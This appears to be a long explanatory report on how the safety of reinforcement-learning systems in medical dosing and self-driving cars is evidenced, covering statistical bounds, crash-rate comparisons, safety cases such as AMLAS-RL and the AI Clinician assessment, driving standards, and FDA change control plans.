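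Developers can also use importance sampling to decide whether to replace an old policy with a new one. High-confidence policy improvement calculates a lower bound on the new policy's value and accepts the policy only if that bound is above the old policy's value. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) calls a training algorithm safe if it has a high probability of never returning a policy that performs below a set threshold.

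Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound of this kind:

lower bound = V̂ − b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance of error, and weighted rewards must lie between 0 and b. If the reward is 1 for survival and all weights are 1, then b is 1, and about 600 patients are enough to bring the 95% bound within 0.05 of the estimate. If weights can reach 87, the same precision takes about 4.5 million patients. Sharper inequalities reduce the number of patients needed, but it remains high when weights are large.

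The bound covers only the error that arises when the patients in the records are unrepresentative by chance. It does not cover wrong estimates of the doctors' probabilities, missing information about patients, or changes in medical practice since the hospital collected the data. Like Papini and colleagues' guarantee, it also concerns only the average patient.

Testing many candidate policies weakens the bound too. If 20 policies are all slightly worse than the old one and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Developers face this risk when they train a policy several times and keep the run with the highest estimate. Zhao recommends a final evaluation on records that were not used for tuning.

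Berducci and Grosu count violations of each safety requirement separately and set a limit for each. A developer could count sudden changes in vasopressor dose as violations, and reject any policy unless the upper bound on its rate of sudden changes is below, for example, 4%. A policy with a better average outcome could still fail because its doses changed suddenly too often.

### Limiting how many people a treatment harms

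A treatment that helps 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount improves the average outcome. Jin and Egami (2026) use this example in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* to argue for limiting harm to individuals directly. Their method covers a single yes-or-no treatment with a good or bad outcome. Someone is harmed if they would have done well without the treatment but do badly with it. The method keeps the probability that it treats and harms a new person at or below a chosen limit, α.

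In its simplest form, the method uses people who received the treatment in a randomised trial, and a model that predicts who will do well. For each new person it calculates

p = (1 + number of treated people who did badly despite predictions at least as good as the new person's) / (1 + number of treated people)

and recommends treatment if p is at most α. With 199 treated people and a limit of 10%, at most 19 of them may have done badly despite equally good predictions.

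The limit holds even if the predictions are poor. Suppose the new person would do badly if treated. Before anyone looks at the data, that person is interchangeable with the 199 in the trial, and at most 20 of these 200 people can have one of the 20 best predictions. The chance of wrongly treating the new person is therefore at most 10%. The calculation is cautious because some people who did badly would have done badly even without treatment. The full method is less cautious because it also uses data from untreated people who did well.

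The guarantee assumes that new patients come from the same population as the trial. If doctors chose the treatments instead of assigning them at random, the records must also contain everything that affected both the choice and the outcome. The guarantee then holds only approximately, in large samples, and requires an accurate model of either the doctors' choices or the outcomes. When Jin and Egami deliberately made both models wrong in a simulation, the harm rate could moderately exceed the limit. In their other simulations, the method kept the harm rate within the limit, while three alternatives greatly exceeded it. Those simulations used the worst possible relationship between outcomes with and without treatment, which violated an assumption of one alternative.

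They also applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, with a harm limit of 2.5%. By a cautious estimate, treating all 667 people in the test group would harm 3.9% of them. The method chose to treat 605, which lowered the harm estimate to 2.5%, while the estimated share whose belief ended below a set cutoff fell only from 27% to 25%. Each harm estimate is uncertain by about one percentage point, so the data do not firmly establish that treating everyone would have broken the limit.

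The limit on harm applies to everyone the method considers, including those it leaves untreated. With a 10% limit, a policy that treated only a tenth of people could harm everyone it treated and still comply. Repeated dosing can add to the harm. If each of 18 decisions could harm 2.5% of patients, the total could reach 45%. Each dose also changes the patient's condition, so by the second decision the patients may no longer resemble those in the trial.

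### Staying safe between check-ups

A patient can become dangerously ill between decisions even if every measurement at a decision point is acceptable. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, train policies that choose both a treatment and the time of the next check-up. Their method guarantees that, with a chosen probability, the patient stays within a safety limit for the entire period.

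To achieve this, the method applies a stricter limit at each check-up. Suppose lactate must stay below 8.5 mmol/L and could rise by at most 0.5 an hour. A patient whose next check-up is in four hours must be below 6.5 now, or below 8 if it is in one hour. The actual formula allows for faster growth and random disturbances. The method can fail at a check-up if the disturbance is larger than expected or the patient is already above the stricter limit. To keep the total risk below 5% over eight check-ups, each of these two failures can have a probability of at most 0.31% per check-up.

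The proof assumes that developers can bound how fast the patient's condition changes and that each check-up reveals the full state. Learning from records also requires data that cover the treatments the policy might choose. The guarantee applies only to the finished policy, not to its actions during training.

Wang and colleagues tested the approach in a simulator of one representative sepsis patient, based on MIMIC-III records. The table shows how often simulated patients stayed within the lactate limit. CPO and PCPO use the safety limit during training, while TRPO and SAC do not.

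| Training method | Check-ups at equal intervals | Policy chooses the timing |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.6% | 100% |
| PCPO | 4.6% | 99.6% |
| TRPO | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| SAC | 0% | 25.8% |

Although the improvement is striking, the experiments did not test the guarantee, because they used a constant safety margin instead of the calculated one and measured safety only after hour 20. The limit of 8.5 is also lenient, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because doctors associate levels above 4 with a much higher risk of death. The five random seeds varied the test conditions for each trained policy, so the small spread in results across seeds does not show whether a second training run would produce an equally safe policy.

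### From records to the ward

Zhao arranges the evidence for a medical policy in six steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones. The last column of the table applies these steps to unstable decisions, which are not Zhao's main subject.

| Step | Typical evidence | What it can reveal about unstable decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Clinicians review the states, actions and rewards | The state omits the previous dose or insulin still in the body |
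| Identification | Checks for rare treatments and missing data | The policy recommends doses that doctors hardly ever gave |
| Estimation | Several off-policy estimates with their uncertainty | Few patients' records match the policy |
| Stress testing | Subgroups, changed conditions and worst cases | Doses change with small measurement errors or between training runs |
| Prospective study | Silent trials, randomised trials and limited release | Doses jump when live data arrive late or need correction |
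| Monitoring | Outcomes, actions and clinicians' overrides | Doses shift as patients, practice or software change |

Zhao considers results from the early steps useful for ruling out poorly supported policies and finding promising ones, but objects to describing a high estimated value as a clinical improvement. Studies should state the highest step they have reached.

Zhao's stress tests include varying the reward. If small changes produce very different policies, there is a problem with the reward, and the study has not identified a best policy. The same reasoning applies to the random starting point of training, although Zhao does not discuss repeated training runs. A developer could train 20 policies on the same records and count how often their recommendations for the same patients differ by more than one dose level. Clinicians could then review the cases where the policies disagree most.

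In a silent trial, the software receives live hospital data and makes recommendations that clinicians do not see, so its choices pose no risk to patients. This exposes problems that may not appear in tidy historical records. For example, a recommendation may flip when the laboratory corrects a result, or several trained copies of the software may disagree about a patient currently on the ward.

However, neither a silent trial nor a replay of old records can show how patients respond to the policy's doses, because the doctors' doses determine what happens next. The insulin controller that kept correcting the same high reading might look reasonable in either test. Its repeated doses would never accumulate in the patient, and each new reading would reflect glucose that a doctor had already brought under control.

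Researchers can find such a feedback problem only with a simulator or a study in which the recommendations affect treatment. Clinicians in such a study may reject the worst recommendations, so a good result applies to the clinicians and the policy together. It would be poor evidence for a closed-loop controller that gave the recommended doses with nobody checking them. Researchers therefore need to record every override, including the dose the patient would otherwise have received.

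### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose each trial has an independent probability p of an accident. The probability of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate at about 3/n. So if no patient in a silent trial of 300 has a dangerous dose jump, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The approximation is too crude for five training runs, but if none produces an unsafe policy, the exact equation gives an upper bound of 45%. It would take about 300 runs without an unsafe policy to show that fewer than 1% of runs produce one.

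Road deaths are much rarer. The US rate was 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022 and 1.11 in 2019, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than the 2022 figure, a driverless fleet would need

3 ÷ 0.0000000134 ≈ 224 million miles

without a death. Matching the 2019 figure would take 270 million. A single death would raise the first distance to about 354 million miles, even if another driver caused it.

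Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which is enough for such a calculation. But the national average includes rural roads, motorways and old cars, whereas Waymo has driven mostly in a few cities. The rule also holds only if every mile carries the same independent risk, but the San Francisco power cut affected hundreds of Waymo's cars at once, and new software can change the risk overnight.

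### Do driverless cars crash less often than people?

Less serious crashes are common enough to compare directly. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. The website Human Progress reports that injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and those involving cyclists were 82% less frequent.

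Comparing insurance claims avoids some of the differences in how people and companies report crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison in which Waymo cars drove 25.3 million miles with 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison included only drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

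*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a newer study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent US research group, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same areas. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

| Comparison per mile | Waymo's rate relative to human drivers |
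|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |
| All such crashes in Phoenix | 76% lower |
| All such crashes in Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| All such crashes in San Francisco | 35% lower |
| All such crashes in Austin | 4% higher |

Waymo had 64 such crashes, so allowing only for chance, the overall reduction is between roughly 60% and 76%, which is still large. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the human rate for all four areas, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance.

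The study excludes freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate, so it could not have revealed the failures that led California to ban the cars from its freeways in November 2026. It also depends on the researchers' judgement. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies and counted only the 22% they considered serious enough. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so their crash rates cannot be calculated.

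Waymo's cars were hit from behind less often than human-driven cars, which suggests they don't often brake for no reason, since that should lead to more such crashes. But the reduction was much smaller than for rear-end crashes in which Waymo's cars hit someone else, so unnecessary braking could still have caused some of the crashes.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) looked for other signs in federal crash reports. In sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, the driverless car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. This is consistent with driverless cars stopping in awkward places, but the reports do not establish why they stopped. Jang also warns against comparing crash severity without accounting for empty cars. About half of the driverless vehicles that crashed had no passengers, which explains roughly 42% of the apparent difference in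 how often crashes caused injuries.

All these results describe complete driving systems, not reinforcement learning alone, and a system with a low crash rate can still cause long delays or block ambulances.

### What simulation adds

In a simulator, developers can change a dangerous scene one detail at a time, such as the pedestrian's speed, and find the point at which the car starts to switch between braking and continuing. They can also test 20 separately trained policies in exactly the same scene, which is impossible on a road.

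Simulation can also make rare events common. Suppose a pedestrian steps out unexpectedly on one drive in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 2% of those cases. A million ordinary simulated drives would contain about two collisions. If every simulated drive includes the pedestrian, 10,000 drives contain about 200 collisions, and weighting each collision by 1/10,000 recovers the true rate of two per million drives. This is importance sampling again, but here the developer chooses the conditions so that the weights stay small.

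*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assessed the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. The system demonstrated 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also found dangerous situations that nobody had known would cause it trouble. A good record for one company's cars is not evidence that another system is safe.

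The results still depend on what the developer puts into the simulator. If unexpected pedestrians are ten times as common as assumed, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. In simulations that replay recorded traffic, the other vehicles follow their original paths whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, the vehicle behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Simulated drivers that react to the tested car avoid this error, but developers then have to check that they react like people.

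Developers can check a simulator by simulating drives that the car has already made and comparing the amount of hard braking with the real logs. Agreement on ordinary drives gives some confidence in the simulator, but little evidence of how well it handles emergencies that are missing from the logs. Even on a simple task, Ahn and colleagues' policies did far worse on a real robot arm than in simulation.

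### Evidence from before a software update

A self-driving car's crash record is evidence about the software version that was driving. When a developer retrains a policy, even a small change to the network may alter its actions in many situations, as happens in policy churn. Miles driven by the old version are relevant to the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026 and drove about 71 million more by the end of June, or roughly 16 million a month. If it released new driving software every month and a version caused no deaths in its 16 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 19 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 14 times the US rate in 2022. No version would drive far enough for deaths alone to show that it was safe.

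A developer can detect a change in safety sooner by counting more frequent events. At the rate that Teoh and colleagues found, there would be about 20 police-reportable crashes in 16 million miles. A developer could detect a doubling of that rate within a month, but not a rise of a fifth. Hard braking and sudden changes of plan are even more frequent, so a developer could compare them between cars running the old and new versions on the same streets in the same week. That would catch a rise in erratic behaviour early, provided these events predict crashes.

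In simulation, the developer can also run both versions through the same library of scenes and closely examine every scene in which their actions differ. If the versions differ in only a few scenes, the case for counting the old miles is stronger. The comparison can still miss changes in situations outside the library.

A hospital can test a retrained dosing policy in a similar way, by running it on the same patient data as the version in use without giving patients the doses it recommends. Clinicians can then review each large difference in dose before the new version takes over. This would identify patients whose treatment would change abruptly on the day of the update, but it would not establish that the new doses work better.

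## How is the evidence assembled into a safety argument?

A hospital considering a dosing policy may receive a hazard analysis, several off-policy estimates, a proof about a simplified model and the results of a silent trial. A safety case connects such evidence to a claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also includes the context, meaning where, for whom and for which version of the software the claim applies, and an argument for why the evidence is enough. Engineers often draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. A safety case rarely gives the certainty of a mathematical proof, because it relies on judgements such as whether the tests resemble real use.

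### From a hazard to a requirement

A safety case has to trace each requirement for the learned software back to a hazard. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. From 50 metres away, its software must correctly locate anyone on or close to the crossing. The neural network draws boxes around objects, so engineers have to restate this requirement in terms of those boxes. For example, no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Engineers also need robustness requirements, such as that the network must work in every kind of light in which the car will drive. If they translate the hazard into poor requirements, the car can still hit someone even when the network passes every test.

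The safety argument for vasopressors starts with the hazard analysis by Jia and colleagues, which identified that a sudden change in dose can harm the patient. Engineers can then limit how much the policy's recommended dose may change from one decision to the next. They need separate requirements for the pump and the nurse's calculations, because the policy cannot prevent errors in either.

### A short argument about dose changes

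Suppose a developer wants to show that a policy's recommended vasopressor doses do not change abruptly. An invented argument might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The policy recommends an abrupt change in at most 1% of patients. |
| Context | The patients are adults with sepsis in one hospital. The model is frozen, and a doctor makes each final decision. "Abrupt" means a change of more than 0.2 mcg/kg/min between consecutive recommendations. |
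| Definition | This limit covers the changes that could harm patients. Evidence: a review by intensive care doctors. |
| Software | The hospital will use the version that the developer tested. Evidence: both copies give identical doses for the same recorded patients. |
| Test result | Abrupt changes were rare. Evidence: none occurred in a silent trial of 300 patients, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. |
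| Use (weakest link) | Abrupt changes will be just as rare when doctors follow the recommendations. Evidence: the trial used live data from the same hospital. |

The last step is the weakest. Patients in a silent trial receive their doctors' doses, so the trial cannot reveal swings in blood pressure that the policy's own doses might cause. A larger silent trial would lower the 1% bound but would not strengthen this step.

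The developer could instead block any change above 0.2 unless a doctor confirms it. The claim would then hold by design for unconfirmed changes, and the silent trial would matter much less. However, the block could delay treatment in an emergency, a separate hazard that needs its own argument.

Engineers call a reason to doubt such an argument a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a patient whose recommended dose jumped. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim, such as the doctors' doses in the silent trial. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a form for recording each defeater, the parts of the argument it affects and its source. Recording the source helps reviewers separate problems that have happened from hypothetical ones.

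### AMLAS-RL

AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, builds a safety case for a learned component in six stages. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for pedestrians and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues adapted it for reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025).

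| Stage | AMLAS | Change in AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Derive the component's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system | None |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measurable properties of the model | Judge sequences of actions, and identify requirements that conflict with the main goal |
| 3. Data | Prepare separate data for development, internal tests and independent verification | Prepare a plan for each instead |
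| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, choose one and record the reasons | Record the reward function as well |
| 5. Verification | Have a separate team test the model on data its developers have not seen | Follow a plan its developers have not seen, and look for high rewards earned by undesirable behaviour |
| 6. Deployment | Test the complete system and log errors | Log the sequence of states that led to each error |

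The third stage changes most because a reinforcement learning program generates its own data by acting, so there may be no finished dataset to inspect. Developers must examine the source of the data instead, for example by checking that a simulator reproduces the vehicle's movements and covers the conditions the vehicle will meet. SCSC (2022), a professional network for safety engineers, had already reworded one of its objectives for autonomous systems because the old wording assumed supervised learning.

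Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in eight zones that could damage the cargo. The scoping stage produced three requirements:

- reach the goal with energy left on at least 60% of trips
- spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones
- hit the obstacle on no more than 10% of trips

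The policy controls the whole vehicle, so the team did not need to translate these requirements at the second stage. It noted that the limits on collisions and unsafe zones could conflict with reaching the goal. At the third stage, the developers planned 500 training trips and 1,000 test trips, with the objects in random positions. The verification team planned another 500 random trips and 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also planned to build a Markov chain from 5,000 further trips for a model checker to analyse.

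At the fourth stage, the developers rewarded progress towards the goal and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The table shows the test results from this stage and the results of the fifth stage, verification.

| Test | Trips that reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Trips with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
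| Verification, random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

When the vehicle started near the obstacle, it missed the targets for reaching the goal and for time in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the third stage. The vehicle never qualified for the sixth stage, in which the team would have tested complete deliveries and, if necessary, added a shield.

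The independent tests support the method because they exposed a weakness that the developers' tests had missed. But the other results are weaker evidence than they appear. The second requirement limits the time the vehicle spends in unsafe zones on each trip, while the test results give only an average. If the vehicle spent 50 steps there on a quarter of trips and 4 on the rest, the average would be 15.5, even though the longer stays broke the limit. The rates for reaching the goal are also too close to the 60% target to show whether the vehicle meets it. Even with 5,000 trips, a result of 60.4% is compatible with a true rate between about 59% and 62%.

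Another mistake is that the printed formulas for the model checker swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of trips. This is probably a misprint, because the reported results make sense only with the codes the right way round. In a real safety case, a reviewer would have to check which version the team ran.

Under AMLAS-RL, developers should monitor whether training has converged, but the example provides little evidence of convergence. The developers were encouraged by a rising running total of successful trips, but that total would keep rising even if the policy never settled. The example also follows a single trained policy, and none of its requirements covers action oscillation. A developer worried about unstable decisions could add a limit on changes in wheel speed and repeat the training several times.

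### Assessing the AI Clinician

In 2022, Festor and colleagues applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy from 2018. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazardous scenarios, then searched for them in 984,269 recorded decision points.

| Hazardous scenario | Decision points with patients at risk | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
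| High blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, but no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins and a large build-up of fluid, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

They then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a figure they chose by trial and error.

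| Policy | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decision points | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% | 90 |

The clinicians' total is 1,000 lower than the sum of the four scenarios, perhaps because some decisions fit more than one.

The retrained policy made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians, and more than half of that reduction was already present in the original policy. This supports the claim that the policy chooses these particular treatments less often than clinicians did. It only weakly supports the claim that the policy is acceptably safe, because the policy still made 88% as many unsafe decisions as the clinicians, and the study set no limit in advance on how many would be acceptable.

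The number of unsafe decisions is also an imperfect measure of harm. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians probably made some of them deliberately, for example to keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages. The records include some dying patients whose doctors had left low blood pressure untreated. Some of the 18,929 decisions might therefore be right for the patient. The count also excludes any harmful decision outside the four scenarios. None of the scenarios involves a sudden change in dose, so the study provides no evidence for the earlier claim about abrupt changes.

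A shield could remove all remaining unsafe decisions, since software can check each scenario from a few measurements and the proposed dose. Penalties may be less effective because the AI Clinician recommends the same treatment for every patient in a group, even if only some have low blood pressure. A shield would need an exception for patients whose doctors have a reason not to follow the rule.

The fall in estimated value from 99.5 to 90 is hard to interpret because retraining changed the reward as well as the policy. The new reward deducts 30 points for each unsafe decision, so an average of about one unsafe decision for every three patients would explain the whole fall, ignoring discounting, even if survival stayed the same. Worse survival could also explain it. Festor and colleagues say they expected a lower value under the harsher reward, but they conclude that retraining made the policy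 safer without substantially reducing its performance. To test that conclusion, they would need to score both policies with the original reward, or report estimated survival separately from unsafe decisions.

The comparison with clinicians is fairer in one respect, because their value of 0 does not include the penalties, which could only have lowered it. However, all three values come from off-policy evaluation. The middle half of the estimates for the original policy ran from 99.5 to 99.5. A range this narrow may reflect precision, but it can also arise when few patients' records match the policy and nearly all of those patients survived.

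Festor and colleagues did not cover AMLAS's data management stage or test the policy in a hospital, and they describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient.

### What driving standards ask for

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires developers to write a safety case. UL's *Intent and key principles* says the standard prescribes topics to address, including risk analysis, testing and data integrity, but sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk. A developer must therefore decide how often a car may brake without a reason and defend that figure.

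The third edition of UL 4600, which added self-driving lorries, requires both self-assessment and independent assessment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The independent assessor can work for the same company as the development team. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a principal contributor to the standard says this assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable. The development team's experts carry out the detailed technical assessment.

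The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes as a link between the safety case and data from the system in use. Suppose a safety case assumes that a car brakes unnecessarily no more than once every 1,000 km. If the fleet's records show three times that rate, the developer knows the assumption is wrong, even if no car has crashed.

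ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. It defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which include gaps in the specification and poor performance. A braking policy that oscillates because of small sensor errors would fit this description, as would the Uber software that discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. The standard offers a general framework for the safety argument and guidance on design, testing and operation. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed circuit.

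ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both to AI in road vehicles. It explains that AI's uses vary too widely and change too fast for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk, so it sets out principles for writing an argument specific to each project. Developers also have to re-evaluate the argument periodically during use, and the document covers retraining and renewed approval.

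The document covers machine learning in general, but its contents list has a section on deriving safety requirements for supervised learning and none for reinforcement learning. A developer would have to add requirements for things such as exploration, reward design and long sequences of actions, and AMLAS-RL offers some help with these. ISO lists the document as due for revision. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but some regulators require a safety case even when the standards are voluntary.

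### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. Critics argue that this encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

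Critics of safety cases often point to the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Its safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, yet it missed the main dangers. The official review, quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books), blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the review, criticised a culture of "paper safety" and recalled that the review had recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

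Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but reject some other criticisms because those criticisms assume that developers write a safety case only after finishing the system. In AMLAS, developers build the argument alongside the software, so they can still change the design if a step in the argument is weak. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* reports that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment whether or not the rules require a safety case, and sees no systematic bias. This is one engineer's experience, but one disaster is also limited evidence that safety cases generally make bias worse.

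Another response is to have people argue against the system. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching for defeaters throughout development, because outside reviewers tend to arrive late, and describes a "countercase" that argues for the opposite of the main claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) compares this to a trial, in which the biases of the two sides can offset each other. For the dosing policy, one engineer could be assigned to find patients whose recommended doses jump. The engineer would need enough time, access to the software, and no stake in its release.

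The search for defeaters can also be biased. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unsystematic search may become superficial and depend on each reviewer's expertise. Experts also disagree about how much resolving a defeater should increase their confidence, according to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that methods for calculating a numerical level of confidence give trustworthy results in practice.

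One simpler defence is for developers to set numerical limits before seeing the results, which Jia and colleagues did not do for sudden dose changes. Another is to keep the verification plan secret from the people who train the policy, as in AMLAS-RL.

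## What do medical regulators require?

Medical regulators look at how the finished device performs and how the manufacturer controls later changes. They do not appear to require training to converge before they approve a device. The closest term they use is "stability". In FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), it refers to the complete system, including the patient, which is closer to what control engineers mean by stability than to a learning curve levelling off. The European Union's AI Act uses the word "robustness". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks the Act addresses.

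The regulator assesses one version of a dosing policy, so a manufacturer could win approval without showing that the policy's training converged, as long as that version performs well enough. Variation between training runs matters more when the manufacturer retrains the policy and wants to replace the approved version.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues regulations, which manufacturers must follow, and guidance, which describes the agency's current thinking. The word "should" in FDA guidance indicates a recommendation, and a manufacturer can choose another approach that satisfies the law.

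### Agreeing on changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a dosing policy could easily be such a change. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan. If FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

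FDA explained how to write these plans in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it replaced in August 2025 with FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The law on change control plans is binding, but both documents are guidance. They describe the same basic process:

1. The manufacturer describes each change it plans to make.
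2. It writes a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changed versions. The 2024 guidance recommends setting the pass marks for the tests in advance.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.
4. FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device.
5. The manufacturer makes a planned change, follows the protocol and releases the new version if it passes.

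A significant change outside the plan still generally needs a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August 2025 guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide whether a change needs one. Smaller changes need no application, but manufacturers must document them under FDA's binding quality management rules.

The 2024 guidance lists six example devices, including software for ventilator settings. For software that recommends vasopressor doses, an invented plan might look like this:

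| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the policy every six months on recent records. The states, actions and reward stay the same. |
| Test data | Records from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Pass mark for performance | Estimated survival is no lower than with the authorised version. |
| Pass mark for abrupt changes | The recommended dose changes by more than 0.2 mcg/kg/min between consecutive decisions in at most 1% of patients. |
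| Pass mark for consistency | The new and authorised versions differ by more than one dose level in at most 2% of decisions. |
| Release | Patients already receiving a vasopressor stay on the old version until doctors have withdrawn the drug. |

The consistency test is the most likely to reveal variation between training runs. If a plan tested only average performance, the manufacturer could replace one policy with another that recommends different doses. The release rule prevents a sudden dose change on the day of the update.

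Repeated retraining also makes it more likely that a bad version will pass a test by luck, as does testing many candidate policies. Fresh test data would not remove this risk, but larger tests would make each mistaken pass less likely.

### Updates that nobody approves one by one

A change control plan can cover both updates that people review and automatic updates, which FDA calls continuous learning. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), the December 2024 guidance recommends "guardrails that define the range of automatic updates".

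A guardrail's effect depends on which version of the system its limit is relative to. Suppose each monthly update may raise the recommended dose for a given set of readings by at most 5%. If the limit is relative to the previous version, the dose could be 80% higher after a year. If it is relative to the version that FDA authorised, the dose can't be more than 5% higher, however many updates there are.

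In the US, many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the law requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version of the older one from before any changes under that plan. This fixed reference point prevents a series of small updates to one product from gradually shifting the standard for its competitors.

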